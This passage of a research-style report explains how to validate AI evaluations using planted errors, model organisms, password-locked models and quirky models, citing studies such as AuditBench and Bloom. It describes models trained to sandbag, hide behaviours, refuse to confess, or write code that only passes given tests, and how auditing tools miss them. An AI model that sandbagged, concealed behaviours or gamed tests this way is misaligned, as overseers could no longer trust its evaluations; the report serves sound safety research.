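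Artificial errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones. If someone changes a number halfway through a worked solution, the later steps no longer follow from it. A model that makes the same mistake will usually carry it through the later steps, so the solution stays consistent. Artificial errors can also be too tidy. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written bugs tended to be single, textbook mistakes, while real students' errors were messier. So a grader's sensitivity to planted errors is often better read as an upper estimate of its sensitivity to natural ones.

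Planting errors carefully can make them harder to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI asked them to check that a model reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than a set of natural ones. But the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the ones that people overlook.

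Comparing planted errors with a model's own is one way to check how realistic they are. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took solutions in which a model had gone wrong, cut them off just before the first mistake, generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point, and checked whether the model's actual mistake was among them. It nearly always was, although the method reproduced some models' mistakes much more often than others'.

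People also need to read the planted items. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit silently cut off the texts that one model wrote for a test of graders. This created a false effect, which larger samples and a replication made more convincing.

### When the graded model changes

A grader's error rates depend partly on whose answers it is grading. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of an older model's errors are blatant, the grader's sensitivity on that model is 84%. If only 20% of a newer model's errors are blatant, its sensitivity drops to 51%. If both models make errors in 20% of their answers and the grader raises no false alarms, it will report error rates of about 17% for the older model and 10% for the newer one. Correcting both rates with the 84% sensitivity measured on the older model gives 20% and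 12%, so the newer model still appears more accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case, from a real comparison. Mistral Large graded two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the raw grades. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero when a grader does no better than chance, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

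Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts with human labels on a sample of each model's answers and adjusts them using the grader's scores, giving those scores less weight when the grader is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

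Lee and colleagues defend the shared correction by arguing that it still works when the proportion of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. Several rival methods, including basic PPI, do not. But the shared correction needs the grader's error rates to stay the same, and Fiedler's biology results show that they may not. Evaluators therefore need to label some of the new model's answers and check whether the grader's error rates have changed before relying on an old calibration.

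A small sample can miss an important change in a grader's error rates. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly tied, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in those rates. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

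## Choosing a known difference and confirming that it exists

Once the tasks and the grader have passed their own checks, evaluators can test the whole evaluation by running it on two systems that they know to differ. A known difference is one established without using the evaluation under test. If the evaluation doesn't detect the difference, some part of the setup may be hiding real differences.

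Suppose an evaluation measures how well models answer questions about long contracts. Its designers could get a known difference in several ways, which vary in cost, realism and how sure anyone can be that the difference exists.

### Sources of a known difference

The easiest way to get a known difference is to use two existing models, such as a larger and a smaller model from the same family, or an early and a late checkpoint of one model (copies saved at different points in training). The difference is realistic because these are ordinary models. But evaluators usually know only that one model is better in general, and that model may not be better at reading contracts.

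Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* used ordinary models to check a measure of how consistent a model's preferences are. Within each model family, the measure rose with capability. This result supports the measure only if more capable models really have more consistent preferences, which would need separate evidence.

Natural pairs also differ in many ways at once. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, studied whether a model's predictions reveal which sentences were in its training data. Two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, have public training data, so Nik Khah could count how often a sentence appeared in each family's data. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-2's data and about 10 times in Pythia's.

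If exposure during training has a lasting effect, the model family trained on a sentence more often should predict it better. When Nik Khah compared six novels as wholes, the correlation between extra exposure and prediction error was −0.94 for one pair of models. Among sentences from the same novel, it was only −0.08. The gap probably arises because one family predicts certain authors better for reasons unrelated to how often it was trained on them.

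Evaluators can also create the difference themselves (a planted difference). The quickest way is through prompting, for example by telling one copy of a model to ignore every termination clause and leaving another copy unchanged. But the prompted model may disregard the instruction or apply it too widely. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used prompting or training to give small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation was about military topics. Some prompted versions showed their quirk in up to 12.5% of responses where it didn't belong, while no trained version in the main comparison exceeded 1.0%.

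A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some behaviour or limitation. Making one requires data, computing power and access to the model's weights, but the behaviour then persists without a special instruction. Researchers disagree about how closely this behaviour resembles behaviour that arises naturally.

Evaluators can create a known difference by deliberately damaging a capability. If software cuts off the second half of every contract, questions about the missing text should become harder. Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision is just as easy, but the effect is much less predictable, since it may barely change the answers or add noise everywhere. Nik Khah ran the largest models at 8-bit precision to fit them on one graphics card, and warns that the added noise could have hidden a trend.

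Finally, evaluators can keep the model the same and change the test items, for instance by deleting the clause that a question asks about. The same model answers both versions, so differences between models can't affect the comparison.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Certainty about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller model, or late and early checkpoint | Low if both are available | High | Low for any one ability |
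| Prompted behaviour | Very low | Usually low | Moderate, since the model may ignore or over-apply the prompt |
| Trained behaviour | High | Disputed | High after a separate check |
| Lower numerical precision | Low | Fairly high, since developers also compress models | Low until someone measures the effect |
| Truncated context | Low | Moderate | High for questions that need the missing text |
| Altered test items | Low to moderate | Depends on the alteration | High if someone checks the altered items |

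### Starting with an obvious difference

The designers of the contract evaluation could start with the earlier check of removing the input, comparing a model's scores with and without the contract. If the scores are about equal, the designers need to fix the setup before testing a smaller difference, because the same fault could also cause a null result there. After that, they can hide half the contract, then a single clause, and then compare two models of similar ability.

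A test's success on an obvious case is weak evidence that it will work on subtle ones. In Nik Khah's simplest test, a sentence counts as probable training data if the model predicts it well. The test's score is the chance that the model predicts a random training sentence better than a random control sentence, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.83 for famous lines, which typically appeared about 1,200 times in the training data, and 0.60 for ordinary sentences from the middle of novels, which typically appeared a few dozen times. Someone who had tried only the famous lines would have greatly overestimated how well the test works on ordinary text.

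An obvious case can also be too easy to be useful. Nik Khah's first set of sentences came from the openings of novels, and the simple test already scored 0.90 on it. That left so little room for improvement that a second method could have added useful information without clearly raising the score.

With a trained behaviour, evaluators can make a graded series by blending the organism's weights with those of the original model:

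blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

At q = 1 blending gives the full organism, and at q = 0 it gives the original model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used blending to undo side effects of training, but it also produces weaker versions of the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't weaken in proportion to q. One of their models, which had learned to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, gave the biased answer 72% of the time at full strength and about as often at q = 0.8. The rate fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower. Evaluators therefore need to measure the behaviour at each value of q they use.

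### Confirming the difference with a manipulation check

*On "Model Organisms"* (2026) distinguishes between studying a model with a specific intervention and studying a model with a specific property. Someone who trains a model on flattering replies knows what the intervention was, but still has to find out whether the model now flatters people. A separate measurement to find this out is called a manipulation check. The term comes from psychology, where an experimenter who tries to make people anxious also asks whether they feel anxious.

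Using the evaluation under test to confirm that the difference exists is circular. Suppose researchers train ten models to flatter, the training works on eight, and the evaluation detects flattery in four of those eight. Its true sensitivity on these models is 50%. If the researchers discard every model in which the evaluation finds no flattery, they keep only the four it detected, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If they assume without checking that all ten models flatter, its sensitivity appears to be 40%.

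An evaluation can still be useful when a reliable independent check exists, because the check can use information that evaluators won't have in practice. Szablewski and colleagues knew which quirk each model had and what triggered it. They gave the models prompts designed to trigger the quirk, and a language model counted how often it appeared. They then tested whether several interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations, could reveal the quirk to someone who didn't know what it was.

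They also counted how often the quirk appeared on prompts that should not trigger it. Wang and colleagues made the same check with pairs of medical questions that differed only in a patient characteristic. One bias they planted was choosing low doses for Asian patients. A model that chose low doses for everyone would often choose them for Asian patients without having any racial bias, so the researchers also required the model to choose low doses rarely on the matching questions about other patients.

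The strength of the behaviour also matters, especially when researchers compare several organisms, because a tool may do better on one organism simply because that organism's quirk appears more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They also excluded some submarine models whose ordinary outputs revealed the quirk. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with planted behaviours, likewise avoids models that freely confess, because anyone could detect their behaviours by asking.

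A separate check can still share a fault with the evaluation. If both use the same grader and it fails to detect polite flattery, both will miss those cases. Calibrating the check's grader against human labels reduces this risk.

Altered test items need checking as well. Nik Khah made control sentences by changing a word or two in famous lines, then searched the training data to confirm that the new versions were absent. Two of the twelve were variants that people had already written. The search also needed a positive control, because a broken index returns zero matches too. Nik Khah therefore began every batch by searching for a phrase known to be in the data, "It is a truth universally acknowledged".

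### Matching the negative control

A negative control should be as similar as possible to the positive control, except that it lacks the effect. Otherwise the evaluation may appear more sensitive than it is.

Nik Khah tested the same twelve famous lines against two sets of controls: the ten edited lines that were absent from the training data, and twelve newly written modern sentences of similar length. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the test scored 0.83 against the edited lines and 0.94 against the new sentences. This means the famous line was easier for the model in about 100 of the 120 possible pairings with an edited line, and in about 135 of the 144 pairings with a new sentence.

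The model and the famous lines were the same both times, so only the controls could have changed the score. The new sentences are in plain modern prose, while most of the famous lines are in older literary English, and the model may have responded to the style. The edited lines keep most of the words of a famous line, which may make them easier to predict even though the exact sentence is new. The experiment can't show how much the style and the shared wording each contributed.

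The 0.11 gap is also uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.65 to 0.98 for the edited lines and from 0.85 to 1.00 for the new sentences. Overlap doesn't prove that the two kinds of control are equivalent, particularly when both comparisons use the same twelve lines, but Nik Khah treats the gap as an estimate and does not claim to have shown a reliable difference. With a larger model of 13 billion parameters, both scores were 1.000, so those results could not show whether the choice of control mattered.

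Even a one-word edit is not a perfect match for the original sentence, because the original word usually fits better than a substitute. Among the ordinary sentences, the original was easier for the models to predict than its edit in at least 92% of pairs. If memorization were responsible, this advantage should grow with the number of copies in the training data, but it showed no clear growth between 1 and 999 copies. An evaluator who compared each sentence with its own edit would get a score above 0.9 and might conclude that the test detected training data, even though the score mostly reflected how well the original words fit.

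Nik Khah exposed this problem by varying the supposed cause and checking whether the result changed too. Another remedy is to make the same kind of change to both groups being compared. Some membership tests reword both the training sentences and the controls, so any effect of the rewording applies to both.

The same reasoning applies to model organisms. Researchers often compare an organism with the original model, but only the organism has had extra training. A closer control is a harmless model trained in the same way, with the same amount and format of data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the control could be trained on true ones.

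Szablewski and colleagues used a related control to estimate how often a tool would seem to reveal a quirk by chance. They scored its output for models with one quirk as though it should reveal a different one. Many results from the logit lens, which translates internal activations into words, were no better than this background level.

### Do model organisms resemble natural cases?

A harmless control is especially important if training leaves traces of its own. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 organisms, including models trained on documents that contained false facts. They gave each organism and its original model the same random web text and averaged the difference between their internal activations over the first five tokens. When they translated this difference into words, it often revealed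 the subject of the training, even though the web text was unrelated.

An AI agent that had this information and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, so a tool that works well on these organisms may fail on a behaviour that arose during broader training. For the models trained on false facts, naming the general topic counted as a success, but a harmless model trained on true baking facts might well have revealed "cake" too.

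Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, make the objection more general. Training on one narrow kind of data can make the planted idea unusually prominent and let the rest of the model's behaviour drift. They also suspect that what the model learns this way is fragile. Password-locked models, for example, are trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. A researcher who had worked on them estimated, in a comment on the post, that because of fragility, recovering the ability had taken 2 to 10 times fewer training examples than it otherwise would.

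Training can also damage a model in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment found that organisms followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than their original models, although most still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Earlier researchers often didn't look for such damage. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier works on organisms. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

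Damage doesn't always make the planted behaviour easier to find. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 organisms that followed hidden decision rules, this time teaching them to prefer one response over another rather than to copy example answers. This restored much of their lost conversational ability, and the logit lens improved most on the organisms that recovered most. Among their medical models, those with a racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they mean evaluators can't assume that a damaged organism is an easy test.

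One proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces, although one model also lost some of its planted belief. Later results are less encouraging. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data and tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models began to use features of chat text such as bullet points.

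A stronger reply to the objection is to build the same behaviour in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues trained models with seven methods, then trained further models on those models' outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their outputs, although the quirks were about equally strong. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another. An estimate of sensitivity from a single training method could therefore be far too high or too low. Ward (2026) argues in *Three types of model organism* that researchers can be more confident in a finding when independently built organisms agree. But such organisms could still share some feature that natural cases lack.

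Ward also argues that some organisms are meant to show how a problem could arise in realistic training, while others are deliberately hard cases for testing safety methods. A hard case doesn't have to be realistic if it is harder than the real one, because a method that handles it should handle the real one too. One commenter objected that merely hoping a case is harder is poor security thinking, and that organisms can show that a failure is possible but can't show that it is absent. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the case is harder. The traces that Minder and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that many existing organisms are harder than the real case.

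Arcadia Alignment's post led to a sharper disagreement in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The team had found that one AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before training. An AuditBench developer replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, and that their main results came from a different set of models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak because, for example, a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought the planted quirks were too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditing methods, but did not consider the models broken.

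Arcadia Alignment's own figures support that narrower criticism. In one group of AuditBench models, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41% came after prompts unrelated to AI or technology. An auditor could notice the odd names without being good at finding hidden behaviour. Testing an auditing method on a harmless model trained on documents about the same fictional laboratory would show whether the method was responding to the planted behaviour or only to the names.

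## Testing evaluations on planted capabilities and behaviours

Ordinary models make poor tests of elicitation methods because nobody knows how well the models would do with better prompting or training. Researchers can instead hide a capability in a model and test whether an elicitation method recovers it. Similarly, they can plant a behaviour such as flattery and test whether an evaluation detects it.

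### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can add the password to confirm that the model has the hidden capability, which gives the experiment a built-in manipulation check.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" defines a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, so a model that needs a French–English dictionary in its prompt hasn't shown that it can translate French. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might work. With a password-locked model, the experimenters know that a prompt containing the password works, and they test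 whether a method can bring out the capability without it.

The scores with and without the password also give a scale for measuring elicitation:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a password-locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it. If an elicitation method raises its score to 50% without the password, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%. An evaluator who saw only the 50% score couldn't tell whether the method had found most of the capability or very little of it.

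Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks, using separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test. In their main experiment, they trained each locked model on correct worked answers (demonstrations), without using the password.

| Task | Problems | Result of training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to the password score, often with most of the gain from one demonstration |
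| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the password score, often with most of the gain from one demonstration |
| Explaining a fault in code | 3,726 | Fast improvement that stopped well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Close to the password score, but most of the gain took a few hundred demonstrations |

One worked answer can't teach a model to program, so it must have brought out an ability the model already had. But training on hundreds of demonstrations might teach an ability as well as reveal it. Evaluators can check for this by training a model that never had the ability on the same demonstrations and measuring how much it improves.

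The researchers did run a different negative control. They trained the locked models on the weak model's answers, which don't demonstrate the hidden skill, and correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The lock may be so fragile that almost any further training loosens it a little. If so, some of the recovery in the main experiment is due to the fragile lock rather than the method.

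The shortfall on code faults probably came from the demonstrations. When the researchers used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, scores nearly matched the password score on every task. An evaluator testing a real model won't have those answers. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the locked models far below their password scores, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew in 2024, when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

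Demonstrations in one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. But models with several passwords were less well locked. They did better without the password and worse with it, which left a smaller gap to recover.

The researchers also tried elicitation without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the locked model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults, but only when the locked model already gave enough correct answers to reward. On mathematics, a model imitating the small Pythia-1B was so rarely right that training had few correct answers to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. That model still had the capability, so an evaluator who relied on this method would have wrongly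 reported that it was absent.

These experiments locked models that had already learned the skill, which might have made the lock unusually superficial. To test this, the researchers trained tiny models to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Models locked from the start of training needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. This supports Cloud and Slocum's suspicion that narrow training produces fragile changes, but even the models locked from the start needed few demonstrations to unlock.

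### Harder tests of elicitation

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an elicitation method's success on a model that anyone could unlock is evidence of the model's weakness rather than the method's strength. It classes both prompted and password-locked models as easy cases. However, the heavy training used to make a lock harder might destroy the capability, and a method would then appear to fail when there was nothing left to recover. If the password still produces good answers after the extra training, the capability has survived.

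Sandbagging means performing below true capability on an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that further training worked well on password-locked models, but warned that other kinds of sandbagging may be harder to undo. A model that sandbags because of its own goals, or because of something it works out during the test, may not respond to training the way a model with a simple password lock does.

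Researchers have also tried to recover capabilities by intervening inside a model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They gave four models the same 400 MMLU questions under two prompts. One asked for correct answers, and the other gave the model an incentive to answer wrongly. Since each model's weights were the same under both prompts, any difference in its answers had to come from the prompt.

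The researchers linked pairs of heads whose outputs varied together across the questions, kept the strongest 25% of links, and sorted the heads into groups. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links to others in their own group. The share of possible links within groups fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. As a negative control, they reworded the honest prompt, which changed this share by at most 0.24 points. That is uncomfortably close to the smallest fall, but well below most of the others.

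They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. Switching off any heads might disrupt sandbagging, so they also switched off random sets of the same number of heads, with 20 sets drawn from all heads, 20 from the same layers, and 20 from heads with similar numbers of links. Switching off the selected heads recovered more accuracy than the average for each kind of control, again in all 16 combinations. Accuracy under the honest prompt never fell by more than 1.25 points, so switching them off did little general damage.

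This method relies on knowledge that an evaluator may not have. The researchers chose the heads by comparing a model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it didn't. To do this for a model that sandbags on its own, an evaluator would first need a prompt that produces honest answers, and could then measure the capability with that prompt alone. The method would be more useful if heads chosen on one task also worked on another where no such prompt exists.

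### Bloom and ten planted quirks

Behaviours such as flattery are harder to test for than hidden capabilities, because they have no correct answer to check against and may appear only in certain conversations. Anthropic's tool Bloom builds evaluations for such behaviours from a written description. Language models turn the description into scenarios, run the conversations while simulating the user and any software tools, and score each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript that scores 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour.

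In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested their tool on ten quirks. For each quirk, they compared an ordinary Claude model with a copy whose system prompt told it to have the quirk. They generated 50 conversations with each version and repeated the process three times. They hid the quirk's instructions from the judge and the model running the conversations, so that the tool couldn't identify the altered copy by reading its prompt.

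Bloom separated the two versions on nine of the ten quirks, with or without example transcripts. An Anthropic chart gives approximate rates for each quirk, and four of the quirks show how much the difference between the two versions varied.

| Quirk | Ordinary model | Model with planted quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the dignity of objects | About 0% | 68–72% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | About 0% | 43–45% |
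| Writes code that only passes the given tests | About 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with example transcripts) | About 65% | About 57% |

The model may not have deferred to users in the conversations outside the 43–45%, either because the scenario gave it no good opportunity or because it ignored its instructions. The figure therefore doesn't show that Bloom missed the behaviour. Someone would have to label individual conversations to measure the judge's sensitivity. The comparison between the two versions shows only that the evaluation can distinguish them.

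### Why self-promotion was a failed manipulation

On self-promotion, the ordinary model scored about 8 points higher than the one told to promote itself. With 150 conversations per version, a gap that small could easily be chance. The null result could mean that Bloom missed a real difference, or that the instruction didn't create one.

Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The manipulation had failed to create a difference for Bloom to detect, so Bloom's similar scores for the two models were correct. The researchers had tried to avoid this problem by switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 3.7 whenever they knew Sonnet 4 already had a quirk, but they hadn't anticipated this case.

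Only nine of the ten tests therefore contained a difference to find, and Bloom found all nine, so its score should be nine out of nine. If those nine quirks were a random sample of similar quirks, we could be 95% confident that Bloom finds the difference for at least 72% of them. However, discarding a case after a disappointing result is risky, and the researchers report reading transcripts this way only for the quirk that failed. It would be safer to read some transcripts for every quirk, without knowing which model produced them.

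The transcripts also came from Bloom's own scenarios. If these scenarios mostly asked the model to compare itself with human experts, both versions might boast equally, even if only the altered model boasted unprompted. Reading the transcripts would not reveal that difference, but a manipulation check with separately written prompts could show whether it exists.

### The judge and the model running the conversations

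To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

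With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the best judge's correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes the Claude models made, which probably helped those models. A judge could also have a high correlation but score everything too low, which would push genuine cases below the threshold of 7. More reassuringly, Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most on transcripts with very low or very high scores, where a small disagreement is least likely to change the verdict.

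An accurate judge can't score a behaviour that never appears in the conversation. The researchers tested the model that runs the conversations by swapping it for others while keeping the scenarios and the judge the same. In one test, the model being evaluated had been altered to become much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. With most models running the conversations, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one on the 10-point scale, but with GPT-5 it scored only about 1 point higher.

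The researchers don't explain why GPT-5 did so badly here, though they found it better than other models at simulating complex technical settings. Someone who had used GPT-5 to look for this quirk in a new model could easily have got a false null, even with the best judge. Planting the quirk tested the whole process, from writing the scenario to scoring the result, so it exposed a problem that comparing the judge with human labels would have missed.

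### AuditBench and 56 altered models

Bloom starts with a description of the behaviour, and in this experiment the system prompts used the same description. This makes the test easier than a real audit, where the auditors may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* covers this harder case with 56 models, mostly studied by an AI investigator that must work out what is wrong with each one.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which it had appeared. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it copy unrevealing answers or with KTO, a stronger method that also used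 confessions as examples of what to avoid. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of discouraging confession.

As a manipulation check, the researchers ran each model through 50 scenarios meant to trigger its behaviour. All 56 models showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The researchers also looked for unintended behaviours, and found that some models kept writing after their answers and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, and almost all the affected transcripts came from models trained with KTO.

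The cause was a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Without the correction, the mistake could have made many of the altered models identifiable.

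The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
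| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

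The averages combine behaviours with very different success rates. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. More runs would give a more precise success rate for these 14 behaviours, but wouldn't make the 14 more representative of other behaviours.

Success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

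The researchers adjusted the tools using 12 of the models, all with the milder training, and the reported counts for the behaviours involved include those models. This gave the tools a small advantage, which may explain part of their better performance on the easier group, but probably not a difference this large.

### When good evidence didn't help the investigator

The researchers also tested each tool's output without the investigator. In one test, a language model read the output and a description of the true behaviour, then judged whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but gave the investigator little help. The investigator had to think of the behaviour, which is harder than recognising evidence for a known one.

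The investigator sometimes barely used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried it. When it could choose the first words of a model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper model solved much of this problem by generating many varied prompts at once, which explains why the same techniques worked so much better with its help.

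Other tools distracted investigators from better leads. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. A tool that altered activations to increase honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. On the document-trained models with milder training, Petri's summaries lowered the investigator's success rate by 5 percentage points, and the honesty tool lowered it by 11.

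Investigators also misread accurate evidence. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognisable features, highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the behaviour. For the model that grew more cheerful, the investigator had summaries describing the rising enthusiasm but mistook it for flattery.

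Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar problem with a tool that describes activations in words. Its descriptions of a model trained to give risky financial advice usually began with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent reading them took the repeated remarks about style as the main finding, and the mentions of finance rarely affected its conclusion.

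A tool can also help much more with one behaviour than its average suggests. The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit overall, but on a document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with it, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Several other tools did better still on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16.

### Counting false reports with planted words

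An investigator that makes ten guesses per run may name the right behaviour by luck, especially a common one such as flattery. Scoring the output for one model against another model's quirk, as Szablewski and colleagues did, would show how often this happens.

This comparison is easiest when each planted item is a single word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 altered versions of each of four models, with each version trained to conceal a different secret word. Like Minder and colleagues, they compared each altered model's activations with those of its original on neutral prompts, and had their tool describe the difference. They counted how often each secret word appeared in each altered model's descriptions.

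The results form a table with the planted words down the side and the reported words across the top. These invented figures for three words show how to read it:

| Planted word | Reports "book" | Reports "moon" | Reports "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 42% | 1% | 1% |
| moon | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| ship | 41% | 2% | 24% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains the correct reports, and everything else is a false report. A report of "book" is nearly useless because the tool gives it almost as often when the secret is something else, even though "book" has the highest rate on the diagonal. The tool correctly reports "moon" less often than "book", but it reports "moon" about 20 times as often when that is the secret as when it isn't.

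The real tool had this problem. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, it mentioned "book" in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different secret word. It also overused "song", though less severely, and rarely reported the other words falsely. The researchers concluded that this overuse explained the apparently excellent results for "book" and "song".

They then trained the tool further by rewarding it for naming the secret word, and tested it on seven altered models it hadn't seen. For Qwen, correct reports rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Most kinds of false report stayed below 2%, which suggests the tool hadn't simply learned to list more nouns. However, although it stopped wrongly mentioning "leaf" for every model, it began wrongly mentioning "snow" for several, in up to 12.6% of descriptions. It also still rarely found "flag" or "flame", despite the higher average. For Gemma-3-12B, correct reports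 rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

In a version of the training with a smaller reward, the tool learned to describe concealment whatever activations it received, and soon used words such as "hint" and "secret" in nearly all its descriptions. Without the check, this looked like near-perfect detection of concealment, because all the models in that test were hiding a word.

Every model in a table like this has a secret, so the table can't show how often a tool would report concealment in a model without one. Measuring that would require a harmless control model trained on similar conversations.

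### From planted cases to natural ones

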